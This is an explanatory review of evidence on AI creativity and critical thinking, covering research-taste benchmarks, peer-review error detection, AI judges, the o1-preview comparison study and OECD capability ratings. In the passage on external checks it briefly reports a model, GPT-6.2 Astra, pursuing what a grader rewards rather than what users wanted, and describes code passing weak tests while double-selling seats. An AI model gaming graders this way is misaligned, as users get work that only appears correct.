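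The 77% figure is uncertain. Different rules for dropping surplus pairs would have put it between 70% and 82%. Baig and colleagues think their method slightly underestimates agreement because people use a five-point scale differently, and agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. But they checked their filters on the same ratings that produced the estimate, which could make it too high.

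One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 answers. The others agreed with those answers fairly often, so they don't just reflect one person's quirks, but all ten researchers came from two organisations with similar interests. The team analysed recordings of the discussions and found that 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, 21% from different views on how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count, and 17% from a researcher misreading the proposal. Discussion can correct a misreading, but researchers have to carry out the work to find out whether a technique performs as expected.

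The choice of proposals may also have put the models at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 had helped to screen them, so weaknesses that a language model notices easily had probably been screened out before the test began. The experts found the remaining proposals mostly mediocre, giving the top score in 20 of 1,071 ratings and a 1 or 2 in about half.

A model with better judgement than the ten researchers would lose marks on TASTE whenever it disagreed with them. This is a serious limitation, because the study by Si and colleagues, in which researchers spent months carrying out ideas, found that experts' ratings of the ideas only weakly predicted ratings of the finished work. Carrying out a random sample of the 50 proposals would show whether the experts or the models were better at identifying the good ones. This would be slow and expensive, and it might still not give an answer for proposals about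 future systems.

### When an experiment decides

TasteVal, a benchmark by Dane Sherburn (2026), scores models by their results. Each model receives a research problem in AI development, designs experiments, draws conclusions from them and decides what to try next. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, writes and runs the code, so a model can't score well just by being a good programmer. The work stops after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a widely used AI chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time.

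Sherburn measures a model's judgement by how little computing it needs to match an expert's score. If an expert reaches a certain score using 20 chip-hours of experiments and a model reaches it using 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Running fewer useless experiments raises the multiplier. He recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, at least two per task, and used the best attempt on each task as the baseline, which is a harder standard than the average expert.

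Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 and cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average per run. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably ahead of the best experts, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Eight tasks are too few to support a firmer conclusion. Sherburn keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from inspecting them.

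The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores still double about every 14.6 months. Models have thus become much quicker at reaching a given result, but the best result they can reach is improving at the same pace as before.

The difference between the TasteVal and TASTE results may have more to do with feedback than with research taste. A model in TasteVal can propose a poor experiment, see it fail and choose a better one next time, whereas a model taking TASTE has to choose without seeing any results. TasteVal also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test the ability to pick interesting problems, which Sherburn counts as the other main part of research taste.

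### Peer review and planted errors

Scientists normally rely on peer review to judge finished work, but human reviewers perform worse than one might expect. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each of three medical papers and sent them to reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors.

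Son and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 real errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of them. Only about one in 16 of the errors it reported was among the 91, although some of the others may have been real errors that nobody had recorded.

The detection rates of 29% to 33% for people and 21% for o3 are not a fair comparison. Schroter and colleagues planted their errors, while many of those in the later study had already got past human reviewers and so were presumably harder to spot. Models have also improved a great deal since o3. A proper test would give human reviewers and current models the same papers, some with planted errors and some without. It would count false alarms as well as errors found, because an author can deal with only a few wrong objections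 in a review.

Agreement between reviewers is easier to measure. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023), Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 comment on thousands of papers and checked how many of its points a human reviewer had also made. For papers in Nature journals, the overlap was 31%, compared with 29% between two human reviewers. GPT-4 raised points that reviewers tend to raise, which is useful to an author preparing a submission. But reviewers can miss the same flaws. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that AI-written papers have gone through real review and later turned out to have major flaws.

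### AI judges of creative work

Many results in earlier sections rely on AI judges, including the fiction rankings that Schapiro and colleagues used and the originality scores in LiveIdeaBench. These judges do well at scoring short answers. Huang and colleagues found that in selected studies, automatic scores for tasks such as listing unusual uses for an object correlated with human ratings at 0.70 or more.

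A correlation is easier to compare with TASTE after converting it to a percentage of pairs. If the judge's scores and the experts' ratings both follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, the judge puts a random pair in the same order as the experts with probability

*p* = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For ρ = 0.70 this gives 75%, and for OCSAI, a program trained on human ratings of the Alternate Uses Task, it gives 80% (ρ = 0.81). These figures are close to the 77% agreement between the safety researchers, but they are for rating ideas of only a few words about how to use a brick. Huang and colleagues add that most of the evidence covers specific languages and tasks, that scoring across languages is largely untested, and that the evidence doesn't support using the scores to assess individuals.

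Longer and more varied work is harder to judge, partly because people agree less about it. The website Full Bleed describes a design benchmark also called TASTE, unrelated to the one above. Professional designers judged graphic designs on nine criteria, since a poster can have a strong layout but poor colours, which a single mark would hide. The designers agreed only moderately with one another. The site presents the benchmark as evidence of how far AI judges can stray from a professional's opinion, but if two designers often disagree, an AI judge that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong.

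Wadhwa and colleagues warn that AI judges of creative work can confuse quality, variety and usefulness. In CREATE, they reduced this problem by asking the AI judge only narrow questions, such as whether a fact was true, and leaving the rest to the scoring formula. This makes the judge's errors easier to find, but it works only for ideas whose quality depends on parts that can be checked.

A language model can be tested as a judge of ideas without settling whether it evaluates them consciously. An editor who wants to cut 500 story submissions to 50 needs a judge whose choices agree with those of good readers, and she can check that without knowing what happens inside the judge. Some critics think a language model can't evaluate at all. Huang and colleagues set out the argument that human creativity involves conscious evaluation against internal standards, whereas a model's apparent self-criticism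 is only more generated text. The argument may be right about consciousness, but it has no bearing on whether a model's choices agree with those of good readers.

### Choosing among one's own answers

A model can produce a thousand ideas as easily as ten, so its ability to pick the best one matters more than it would for a person. If quality follows a bell curve and a judge's scores correlate with quality at ρ, the idea the judge picks will on average be ρ × *m* standard deviations better than a typical one, where *m* is how many standard deviations the best idea in a set of that size is above the mean, on average. The table gives this gain for three judges, with ρ calculated from the share of pairs each judge orders correctly, using the formula above.

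| Judge | 10 ideas | 100 ideas | 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders 60% of pairs correctly | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Orders 77% of pairs correctly | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Always right | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

A perfect judge choosing from ten ideas gains more than a judge with 60% accuracy choosing from a thousand. The real difference may be larger, because Wadhwa and colleagues argue that in creative work a few ideas are far more valuable than the rest and are hard to find. The 60% and 77% accuracy figures are also on the high side for judges like those in TASTE, which left out the pairs that were hardest to separate.

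TASTE includes a small test of self-evaluation, because Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals and was one of the 19 judges. As a judge, Opus 4.6 picked the proposal that the researcher preferred in 45% of pairs, no better than chance. The research-idea system in the study by Si and colleagues had a similar weakness. It ran a tournament to choose among its own proposals, and reviewers liked the ones it chose at first but not after someone carried them out.

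Earlier models were bad at correcting themselves, even on problems with clear right answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review and revise their solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-4's accuracy fell from about 96% to 92%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 76% to 75%. When the experimenters used the answer key as an outside check to decide when GPT-3.5 should stop revising, its accuracy rose to 84%. The model could often produce a better answer on a second attempt but couldn't tell when it needed one. Developers have since trained models to check their work as they reason, so newer models probably wouldn't lose accuracy this way on problems this easy.

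An AI system needs little judgement of its own when something outside it can check its ideas. A test suite can run its code, an experiment can measure a result, and a proof checker such as Lean can accept or reject a proof. The system can then discard thousands of failures and keep the one success, without having to decide which idea is best. This helps to explain how models can prove theorems that specialists couldn't and still do no better than chance when judging research proposals.

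But the check has to measure the right thing. If the tests for a booking program never try two customers at once, a model can pass every test with a program that sells the same seat twice. Likewise, a method that lowers measured sycophancy may leave models flattering people in ways the measure misses. A system that searches harder is more likely to find such gaps, and Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra pursues what the grader rewards even when the user wanted something else. Someone still has to decide what to check, which takes the critical thinking that the check was supposed to replace.

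### More ideas than anyone can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking. For example, if a laboratory has 10 ideas a month and can test 8, its backlog grows by 2 a month. If AI doubles the ideas to 20 and raises the tests to 10, the backlog grows by 10 a month, even though the laboratory is running more tests. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the scientists were estimating their own time and backlogs, and two of the three organisations behind the study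 sell AI.

A reliable judge could shorten the queue of ideas to test by discarding unsound ones first. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a "first-gate" filter and warn that without one, autonomous research agents may multiply flawed methods instead of speeding up science. They used their benchmark, SoundnessBench, to test how well 12 leading models judge whether the methods in 1,099 real research proposals are sound. Its answer key comes from reviewers. For 327 of the proposals, it also includes the opinions of experts who saw only the proposal, so the models can be compared with people who had the same limited information.

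Even a mediocre filter could be useful. Suppose 30 of 100 ideas are sound, and a model approves 80% of the sound ones and 40% of the unsound ones. A laboratory that tests only the approved ideas would test 52 instead of 100 and find 24 of the 30 sound ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how valuable the six missed ideas were, and the most original ideas may be the most likely to look unsound.

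## What do the assessments that rate both capacities find?

Most studies so far test either creativity or critical thinking, on different models and against different people, so they can't show which of the two a model does better. Two assessments from late 2024 cover both. They seem to disagree about which is stronger, but the numbers behind them support neither ordering. A team based mainly at the University of Georgia gave OpenAI's o1-preview tests of each kind and reported a bigger lead over people in critical thinking than in creativity. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds, asked experts to rate the AI of November 2024, and they rated it one level higher for creativity than for critical thinking.

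### o1-preview on both tests

Latif, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of OpenAI O1 and human performance in higher order cognition*, tested o1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering. They covered seven areas, including critical thinking, creative thinking and logical reasoning, and took all the human averages from other researchers' publications. They had posted the same results in a 2024 preprint, *Can OpenAI o1 outperform humans in higher-order cognitive thinking?*

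The critical thinking test was the Ennis-Weir essay, scored out of 29, in which candidates evaluate the flawed arguments in a letter to a newspaper. The model averaged 24.33 and postgraduates averaged 18.39. The creativity test was the Alternate Uses Task (AUT), which asked for unusual uses for a paperclip, a brick and a can. On a five-point scale for originality, the model's answers averaged 2.98 and university students' answers averaged 1.74.

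Essay marks and originality ratings are in different units, so Latif and colleagues converted each lead into a z-score:

*z* = (*M* − *H*) / *s*

The z-scores here are the model's average minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores. On the critical thinking essay, o1-preview averaged 24.33 and postgraduates averaged 18.39 with a standard deviation of 6.59, which gives (24.33 − 18.39) / 6.59, or 0.90. If the postgraduates' scores follow a bell curve, the model beat about 82% of them. The published z-scores for critical thinking are 0.90 against postgraduates and 1.60 against undergraduates, and the one for originality is 0.71. On these figures, o1-preview was further ahead of people in critical thinking than in originality.

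The published z-score of 0.71 for originality is almost certainly a mistake. Dividing the difference in means (2.98 − 1.74) by the students' standard deviation (0.71) gives 1.75. The published z-score equals that standard deviation, so somebody probably copied a number from the wrong column. A different method is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the same formula reproduces the study's z-scores for systematic thinking, data literacy and logical reasoning. The error appears in both the preprint and the journal version, including the journal abstract. With the corrected figure, the model's lead in originality is larger than either of its leads in critical thinking.

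The preprint's abstract compares the model with undergraduates who averaged 13.8, but its table of human results includes undergraduates who averaged 11.51. The 13.8 is the best result in a four-year study of first-year students at Baker University who had just taken a compulsory year-long course in critical thinking. The 11.51 comes from undergraduates among 100 volunteers whom Hollis and colleagues recruited online, a group that also included the postgraduates. Latif and colleagues had no standard deviation for the Baker students, so they divided the difference between the model's score and theirs by the postgraduates' standard deviation, 6.59, to get 1.60.

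| Test | People | Their average (standard deviation) | o1-preview | *z* as published | *z* by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ennis-Weir | Postgraduates | 18.39 (6.59) | 24.33 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ennis-Weir | Undergraduates after a course | 13.8 (unknown) | 24.33 | 1.60 | unknown |
| Ennis-Weir | Undergraduates online | 11.51 (8.23) | 24.33 | none | 1.56 |
| AUT originality | University students | 1.74 (0.71) | 2.98 | 0.71 | 1.75 |

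The last two rows are the most comparable because neither group had taken a special course. Their z-scores, 1.56 and 1.75, are too close to rank one capacity above the other. The postgraduate comparison is also less informative than it looks, because even a perfect essay, with 29 points, would have been only 1.61 standard deviations above the postgraduates. Against that group, the model could not have shown as large a lead in critical thinking as it did in originality.

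Latif and colleagues also gave the model ten items from the Remote Associates Test (RAT). It solved seven, which they compared with a human accuracy of 44%. But the students behind that figure must have taken a different version of the test, because their two groups averaged 23.80 and 27.38 correct answers. The published z-score of 1.67 doesn't follow from the formula either.

### Three essays and two kinds of marker

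Latif and colleagues describe running ten independent trials in each area, but they list only three Ennis-Weir scores. The model scored 20 with a plain prompt, 26 when told to answer as a college student and 27 when told to answer as a graduate student. The 24.33 is the average of these three scores. With only one essay per prompt, it is impossible to tell whether the role-playing helped or the first essay scored low by chance.

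The choice of prompt affects AI's scores more than which of the two capacities is rated. Compared with the postgraduates, AI has a z-score of 0.24 with the plain prompt, hardly better than their average, and 1.31 with the graduate prompt. The plain prompt is probably the fairer comparison, because the human candidates just took the test. One could still defend averaging the two prompts' scores, because people sitting an exam already know they should write like good students, and a model may need to be told.

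Marking is a bigger problem. The researchers applied the test's own marking guide to the essays but don't say who marked them, how many markers there were or whether the markers knew that a model was the author. A marker who treated partly adequate reasons as good ones could add a point for each of the letter's eight paragraphs, and 8 points is more than the 5.94-point gap between the model and the postgraduates.

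Trained experts rated the originality of the students' uses, while an automatic scorer trained on human ratings rated the model's. Such scorers' marks correlate highly with people's, but they can still be consistently higher or lower. A scorer that added 0.6 to every mark would correlate just as well with the experts. If this scorer did that, correcting for it would lower the model's z-score from 1.75 to 0.90, exactly its lead over the postgraduates in critical thinking. Scoring the students' answers with the same program would have shown whether its marks were higher than the experts'.

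The human samples are a further source of error. On the Ennis-Weir test, the averages that Latif and colleagues collected range from 0.6, for Japanese students writing in English without lessons in critical thinking, to 18.39, for the postgraduates. A model can look brilliant or ordinary depending on which group researchers compare it with. The essays and the lists of uses for a brick also came from different people, so a difference between two z-scores may reflect a difference between the two groups. The online volunteers, for example, had no grade at stake and may have rushed an essay that takes 40 to 60 minutes.

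The journal version describes its human samples inconsistently. Its methods section attributes the AUT baseline to groups of roughly 100 to 200 undergraduates at North American universities, but its results section takes the 1.74 from a study of 68 students. The sample size for one of the data literacy tests appears as 435, 170 and 555 in different places. These discrepancies don't change the model's scores, but they are a reason not to rely on the second decimal place of any z-score in the study.

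One questionnaire in the study, on computational thinking, rates both creativity and critical thinking. Respondents mark its 29 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The model averaged 4.56 on creativity, against 4.18 for people, and 4.80 on critical thinking, against 3.93. The z-scores are 0.60 for creativity and 1.38 for critical thinking, so the model's lead is again larger on critical thinking. But these are self-ratings, and people who rate themselves lower may be more modest or more accurate.

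On the same questionnaire, the model scored exactly 1.00 on every problem-solving item, while people averaged 3.68. Latif and colleagues treat this as their main evidence that the model struggles with open-ended problems. But the result is at least as likely to be a scoring error as a weakness, since the model rated itself at 4.5 or above on everything else. If the problem-solving statements are admissions of difficulty, such as having trouble picturing a solution, a confident model would strongly disagree with all of them, and forgetting to reverse the marks would turn the highest possible score into the lowest.

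In late 2024, o1-preview probably wrote a better Ennis-Weir essay than most undergraduates and probably produced more original uses for a brick than most students, but we can't tell from the study which lead was larger. Latif and colleagues grew more cautious between versions. In the preprint they concluded that the model consistently outperformed people on structured tasks, but in the journal version they call the findings preliminary and point out that their seven tests don't measure a single ability.

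### The OECD's two scales

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI at level 3 out of 5 for creativity and level 2 for "metacognition and critical thinking", where metacognition means monitoring one's own thinking. The ratings use the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales published in June 2025 that cover abilities from language to robotic manipulation. On each scale, level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a level 5 system would reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

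The full descriptions, which the OECD illustrates with everyday tasks, are easier to compare side by side.

| Level | Creativity | Metacognition and critical thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Useful imitation, such as a recipe with one ingredient swapped | Simple, familiar tasks, such as adapting a soup for lactose-intolerant guests |
| 2 | Useful and novel work, such as a story that blends two genres | Partly familiar tasks with gaps, such as a customer's weekly shopping on a budget |
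| 3 | Useful, novel and surprising work, such as winning a video game with an unexpected strategy | A mix of familiar and unfamiliar ideas, such as opening a door with an unknown kind of handle |
| 4 | Work that suits its context as well as most people's would, such as a wedding speech | Ambiguous, unfamiliar problems, such as deciding whether some paperwork has all its attachments |
| 5 | Transformative work that follows the system's own goals, such as an acclaimed international bestseller | Complex trade-offs, such as finding a half-remembered file and judging whether it can be emailed |

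The same level represents different degrees of human ability on the two scales. On the creativity scale, level 4 matches the general population and level 5 matches world-class creators. On the critical thinking scale, a competent office assistant could do the level 5 task in a morning. Going by these examples, a machine as able as an ordinary person would score about 4 for creativity and close to 5 for critical thinking. AI's scores of 3 for creativity and 2 for critical thinking therefore don't show that it is closer to human ability in creativity. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* lists among the limitations that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

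The second scale also covers less of critical thinking than its name suggests. It measures whether a system checks its own strategy, knows how likely it is to be right, and can tell which information it needs. Those are parts of critical thinking, and Facione's panel listed self-regulation as a core skill. But the level descriptions hardly mention judging somebody else's argument, which is the entire task in the Ennis-Weir test. A system could therefore do well on the Ennis-Weir essay and poorly on this scale.

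### How the experts reached a 3 and a 2

The ratings rest only partly on formal tests. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists built the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Where no suitable test existed, the experts used their own judgement. The OECD names creativity as one of the areas without formal assessments, and the two specialists who wrote that scale worked from examples of existing systems. Somewhat more evidence was available for the critical thinking scale, which draws on three tests from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. The specialists who wrote it estimated how much metacognition each question demanded and compared the models' results with those estimates. The tests cover identifying which facts a question requires, recognising whether an answer is knowable, and reasoning from conflicting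 evidence.

Relying on judgement is defensible when the alternative is no rating at all, and the OECD warns that many researchers may disagree with its ratings. But a one-level difference between the scales may result from the different habits of two small groups of authors.

The more serious problem is that the two ratings are for different AI systems. Each scale records the best AI of any type, and the OECD's example of level 3 creativity is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and used strategies that surprised expert players. AlphaZero can't produce text, and it doesn't appear on the critical thinking scale, where the OECD rated large language models. The overview chapter describes language models as typical level 2 systems for creativity and puts the most advanced ones at level 2 for critical thinking, so the models most readers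 have in mind get the same rating on both scales.

A second chapter of the same report gives different ratings. It places GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at levels 2 to 3 on the critical thinking scale. On creativity, it finds that some recent general-purpose models produce surprising output, the mark of level 3, but that most language models struggle to do so. Depending on the chapter, language models were rated the same on both scales or slightly higher on critical thinking, and neither result matches the headline ratings of 3 for creativity and 2 for critical thinking.

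The OECD and the Georgia team also assessed the same generation of AI. The OECD's experts considered o1-preview when they rated problem-solving, and judged it too brittle for level 3 because it still made things up. Around the same time, Latif and colleagues found that it outperformed students on nearly every test. Both findings can be right, since student tests reward a good average while the OECD's levels require consistent performance.

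### An update that is overdue

The OECD's *From PISA to AI* promised an update to the indicators' ratings in early 2026 that would include reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. The update seems not to have been published. Karamanli (2026), in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, a report of 8 September to the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, still describes the indicators as "currently published in beta form". The OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, announces a new product built on the indicators but no new ratings.

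*The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares AI's ratings on the nine capabilities with what each occupation requires. A smaller gap means that AI is closer to being able to do the job. If the delay leaves the capability ratings too low, the gaps will be too wide and jobs will look less exposed than they are.

The OECD's 2024 creativity rating for language models is clearly out of date. The OECD stopped at level 2 because it judged that these models could not produce anything substantially distinct from existing human knowledge. In October 2026, an internal Claude model refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a result that was novel, surprising and valuable to theorists. That meets level 3 on any reading, and it came from a language model rather than a system like AlphaZero.

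Level 4 is harder to judge. Its examples are wedding speeches and letters to newspapers. Expert readers have already preferred short passages by a specially trained ChatGPT to those of graduate writers, which suggests that the quality is within reach. But the OECD also wants consistency, and a model that repeats itself as much as GPT-5.4 did in its word lists might write much the same speech for every couple, though this would show only when the speeches are compared. Level 5 requires a system to set its own goals, but people chose the problems behind all the mathematical results so far.

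Newer evidence on the critical thinking rating is mixed. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over the experts on TasteVal, where a model has to adjust its plans after each experiment, fits level 3 and perhaps level 4. But the OECD's example for level 4 is noticing that some paperwork may be incomplete, and the models on RPCBench objected to only 10% of the requests that left out necessary information. Some of those gaps were trivial, but a system that usually fails to mention missing information can't be reliable at level 4. A fair rating for late 2026 is probably 3, though models do much better when something outside them checks their work.

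Repeating the Georgia team's two tests on current models would give only a limited measure of progress. The o1-preview essays left at most 4.67 points to gain on the Ennis-Weir test, and 2 points if the new model matched the best of the three. On the AUT, GPT-4o scored no better in 2025 than GPT-4 had in 2023.

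## Does ability at one imply ability at the other?

People who do well on creativity tests tend to do slightly better than average on critical thinking tests. The link is too weak to say much about any one person, and it may not hold for language models, which acquire their abilities differently. In models, the two abilities could rise together with general capability, vary independently, or trade off, with one improving as the other declines. The tests may also not be valid for machines, in which case nobody can tell yet which of these is true.

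### Scores in people

Park, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Fostering Creativity and Critical Thinking in College*, tested 103 American and 166 Chinese university students on three measures of creativity and three of critical thinking. The creativity measures were the number of solutions students proposed for everyday problems, the originality of their best solutions, and the number of hypotheses they offered to explain an event. For critical thinking, the students designed an experiment, looked for the flaw in claims such as a woman's belief that her dreams predict the future, and answered five multiple-choice items from the California test. The nine correlations between a creativity measure and a critical thinking measure averaged 0.23 and ranged from 0.02 to 0.33.

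If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.23 means that someone who scores higher than 84% of people on one test can be expected to score higher than about 59% on the other. An employer who used creativity scores to hire critical thinkers would do only a little better than one who hired at random.

The same study contains a much larger figure. Short tests are noisy, because a student may misread an item or have a bad morning, and noise weakens correlations. Park and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how strongly the underlying abilities would correlate without that noise, and got 0.84. A simpler correction uses only their published correlations:

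corrected correlation ≈ *c* / √(*a* × *b*)

Here *c* is the average correlation between measures of different abilities (0.23), *a* is the average among the creativity measures (0.43) and *b* is the average among the critical thinking measures (0.29). The result is 0.65, which is still strong but leaves more room for the abilities to differ. The corrected correlations are relevant to how the mind works, but a teacher or employer has only the noisy scores and should expect a correlation of 0.23.

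The American students scored higher on creativity and the Chinese students on critical thinking, which Park and colleagues interpret as further evidence that the two skills are fairly independent. The groups may not be comparable, since some of the Americans were recruited through a commercial survey website and the Chinese students through online flyers. Combining groups with opposite strengths also lowers the overall correlation, so the correlation within each country was probably a little stronger.

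Results vary widely across other studies. Wechsler, Saiz and colleagues (2018), in *Creative and critical thinking*, tested 291 undergraduates and, by Park and colleagues' account, found only a moderate correlation. Tsai, in *Investigating the Empirical Links between Creative and Critical Thinking*, found a strong one among 140 art and design students in Macau. Questionnaires add another problem, because some respondents may simply agree with most statements. In *A study on the current status and associated factors of artificial intelligence*, a 2026 survey of nursing students, critical thinking disposition correlated with a creative mindset at 0.40, but also slightly (0.12) with the belief that creativity is fixed at birth, which one would not expect of open-minded people.

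There is more research on intelligence. Intelligence tests don't measure critical thinking, but both kinds of test involve reasoning from given information. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies of 34,610 people and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the two abilities, after correcting for unreliable tests. The correlation was 0.20 when researchers counted ideas, and above 0.30 when they told people to be creative and scored the answers for originality. This is probably because someone who is trying to be original has to reject dull ideas, so the task already includes some evaluation.

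The link between intelligence and real creative achievement is weaker. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, found a correlation of 0.16 across 30 studies, with a stronger link in science than in the arts. The table converts these figures into percentages, where 50% would mean that one measure gives no information about the other.

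| What researchers correlated | Correlation | Chance that someone above average on one is above average on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and creative achievement | 0.16 | 55% |
| Creativity tests and critical thinking tests | 0.23 | 57% |
| Intelligence and divergent thinking | 0.25 | 58% |
| Creativity and critical thinking, simple correction for noise | 0.65 | 73% |
| Creativity and critical thinking, Park and colleagues' model | 0.84 | 82% |

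The relationship can also be lopsided in a way that a single correlation doesn't show. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (2026) describes evidence that intelligence is necessary for creativity but not sufficient. If so, a very low intelligence score would be fairly good evidence against sustained creative work, but a very high score would be only weak evidence for it.

### One activity or two stages

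Some philosophers and educators think it is a mistake to separate the two. Paul and Elder (2016), in *The Thinker's Guide to Critical and Creative Thinking*, warn that studying either one alone leaves both mysterious. Bailin (1987), in *Critical and Creative Thinking*, discusses schools' habit of treating the two as separate aims. She rejects the idea that teachers must sometimes accept poorer work for the sake of creativity, because she thinks creativity and quality are too closely connected for teachers to have to choose between them. Bailin (2003) describes the stereotype behind this separation, in which a "strong poet" has the sparkling new ideas and the critic is an "accounting clerk" who checks the books.

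Other researchers divide creative thinking into stages. In the Geneplore model, which Huang and colleagues describe in their review, people cycle between generating rough ideas and exploring what they could become. Brain imaging is roughly consistent with this model. One network of regions is most active during spontaneous association, another supports deliberate evaluation, and a third switches between them. *Pathways to scientific creativity* (2026), a meta-analysis, suggests that critical thinking regulates the balance between producing ideas and evaluating them.

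Dwyer, Campbell and Seery (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Relationship Between Critical Thinking and Creative Thinking*, take a middle position. They argue that creative thinking also involves testing whether an idea would work, but that it differs from critical thinking when information is missing. Someone using lateral thinking, a popular technique for finding unexpected solutions, invents the missing piece, while a critical thinker would rather admit to not knowing.

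These views conflict less than they seem to, because one activity can draw on two abilities. Driving well, for example, requires both steering and anticipating other drivers, but an examiner can test these skills separately and will find candidates who are good at only one. Bailin can therefore be right that good creative work always involves judgement even if the two abilities are only modestly correlated. The brain evidence doesn't settle whether ability at one implies ability at the other, because the two processes can run at different moments in a person who is good at both.

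The disagreement matters more in practice for machines, because engineers can build the part that generates ideas separately from the part that judges them. The short program that beats people on the DAT lists words and judges only how far apart their meanings are. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects proofs but does not write them. Bailin could reply that neither program thinks, but a company that combines such parts with a language model still needs to know how good each part is.

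### Do both rise with general capability?

The best argument that one ability in a model is evidence of the other is that the same things improve both. More computing power and better training have made models better at writing stories and at reasoning exams. GPT-3 came up with less original uses for objects than psychology students did and fell for the same trick questions as people, whereas its successors beat the average person on both kinds of test. So if a model writes far better stories than GPT-3, it probably also reasons better.

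The guess is much less safe for two models of similar strength. Creative writing rankings follow general capability closely, with a correlation of 0.87 for the ranking by users' votes, but that doesn't guarantee a link with critical thinking. If general capability correlates with creativity at *a* and with critical thinking at *b*, the correlation between creativity and critical thinking can lie anywhere between

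*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

With *a* = 0.87 and *b* = 0.4, the range is −0.10 to 0.80. To rule out a negative value, *b* would have to be at least 0.49. Some abilities relevant to critical thinking seem to depend only weakly on general capability. In *ArgBench*, for example, larger models were only slightly better at judging an argument's quality. Creative output doesn't always improve with capability either. Schapiro and colleagues found that stronger models gave less varied answers to repeated requests (a correlation of −0.59 on one benchmark).

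The correlation is weaker still among only the leading models. If creativity and critical thinking correlated at 0.8 across all models ever released, they would correlate at about 0.32 among leading models whose creativity scores were only a quarter as spread out. Buyers usually choose among such models, which can differ sharply in judgement, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did on the nonsense questions in BullshitBench.

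### Producing well and judging poorly

The best argument that a model can have one ability without the other is that models prove new theorems with the help of a proof checker, yet score near chance on the research proposals in TASTE. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one valid proof, which the checker can identify.

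The theorems can't come from blind guessing, though. A model that writes millions of tokens to reach a proof has to abandon dead ends and choose which lemma to try next, and no checker makes all of those choices for it. Models evidently have some judgement in mathematics, where training can reward correct answers. The contrast with TASTE may therefore be between a kind of judgement that gets plenty of feedback and one that gets almost none.

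A high score at producing and a low score at judging don't prove that a model is worse at judging, because the judging test may simply be harder. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries. They treat the evidence as much stronger when one patient can do task A but not task B and another shows the opposite pattern, which they call a double dissociation, because a difference in difficulty can't explain both patients.

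Existing scores weakly show this pattern. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the DAT, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected nearly twice as many nonsense questions on BullshitBench. However, the DAT gap is small, each test measures only part of the ability it targets, and BullshitBench gives credit for blunt refusals.

A better experiment would give several models and a group of people the same twenty practical problems, such as reducing waste in a school kitchen. The models and the people would each propose solutions and rank a set written by someone else. The researchers would then try the solutions out, so that both tasks had the same standard of success. If the models' proposals did better than people's while their rankings did worse, that would show that an advantage at one ability does not imply an advantage at the other, even on comparable tasks.

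### Steering two small models

Training that favours safe, accurate answers could make a model less inventive, because the correct answer to a factual question is often the most common continuation in the training text, and an original sentence is by definition uncommon. Some evidence supports this trade-off. Instruction tuning reduced the variety of small models' word lists, and the larger models in the conditional DAT stayed closer to the cue at the expense of novelty. But neither result shows what happens inside a model.

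In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) changed the internal activity of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and measured the effect on the models' stories and answers to factual questions. A hallucination is a fluent but false statement, measured here as a wrong short answer to a trivia or search-engine question.

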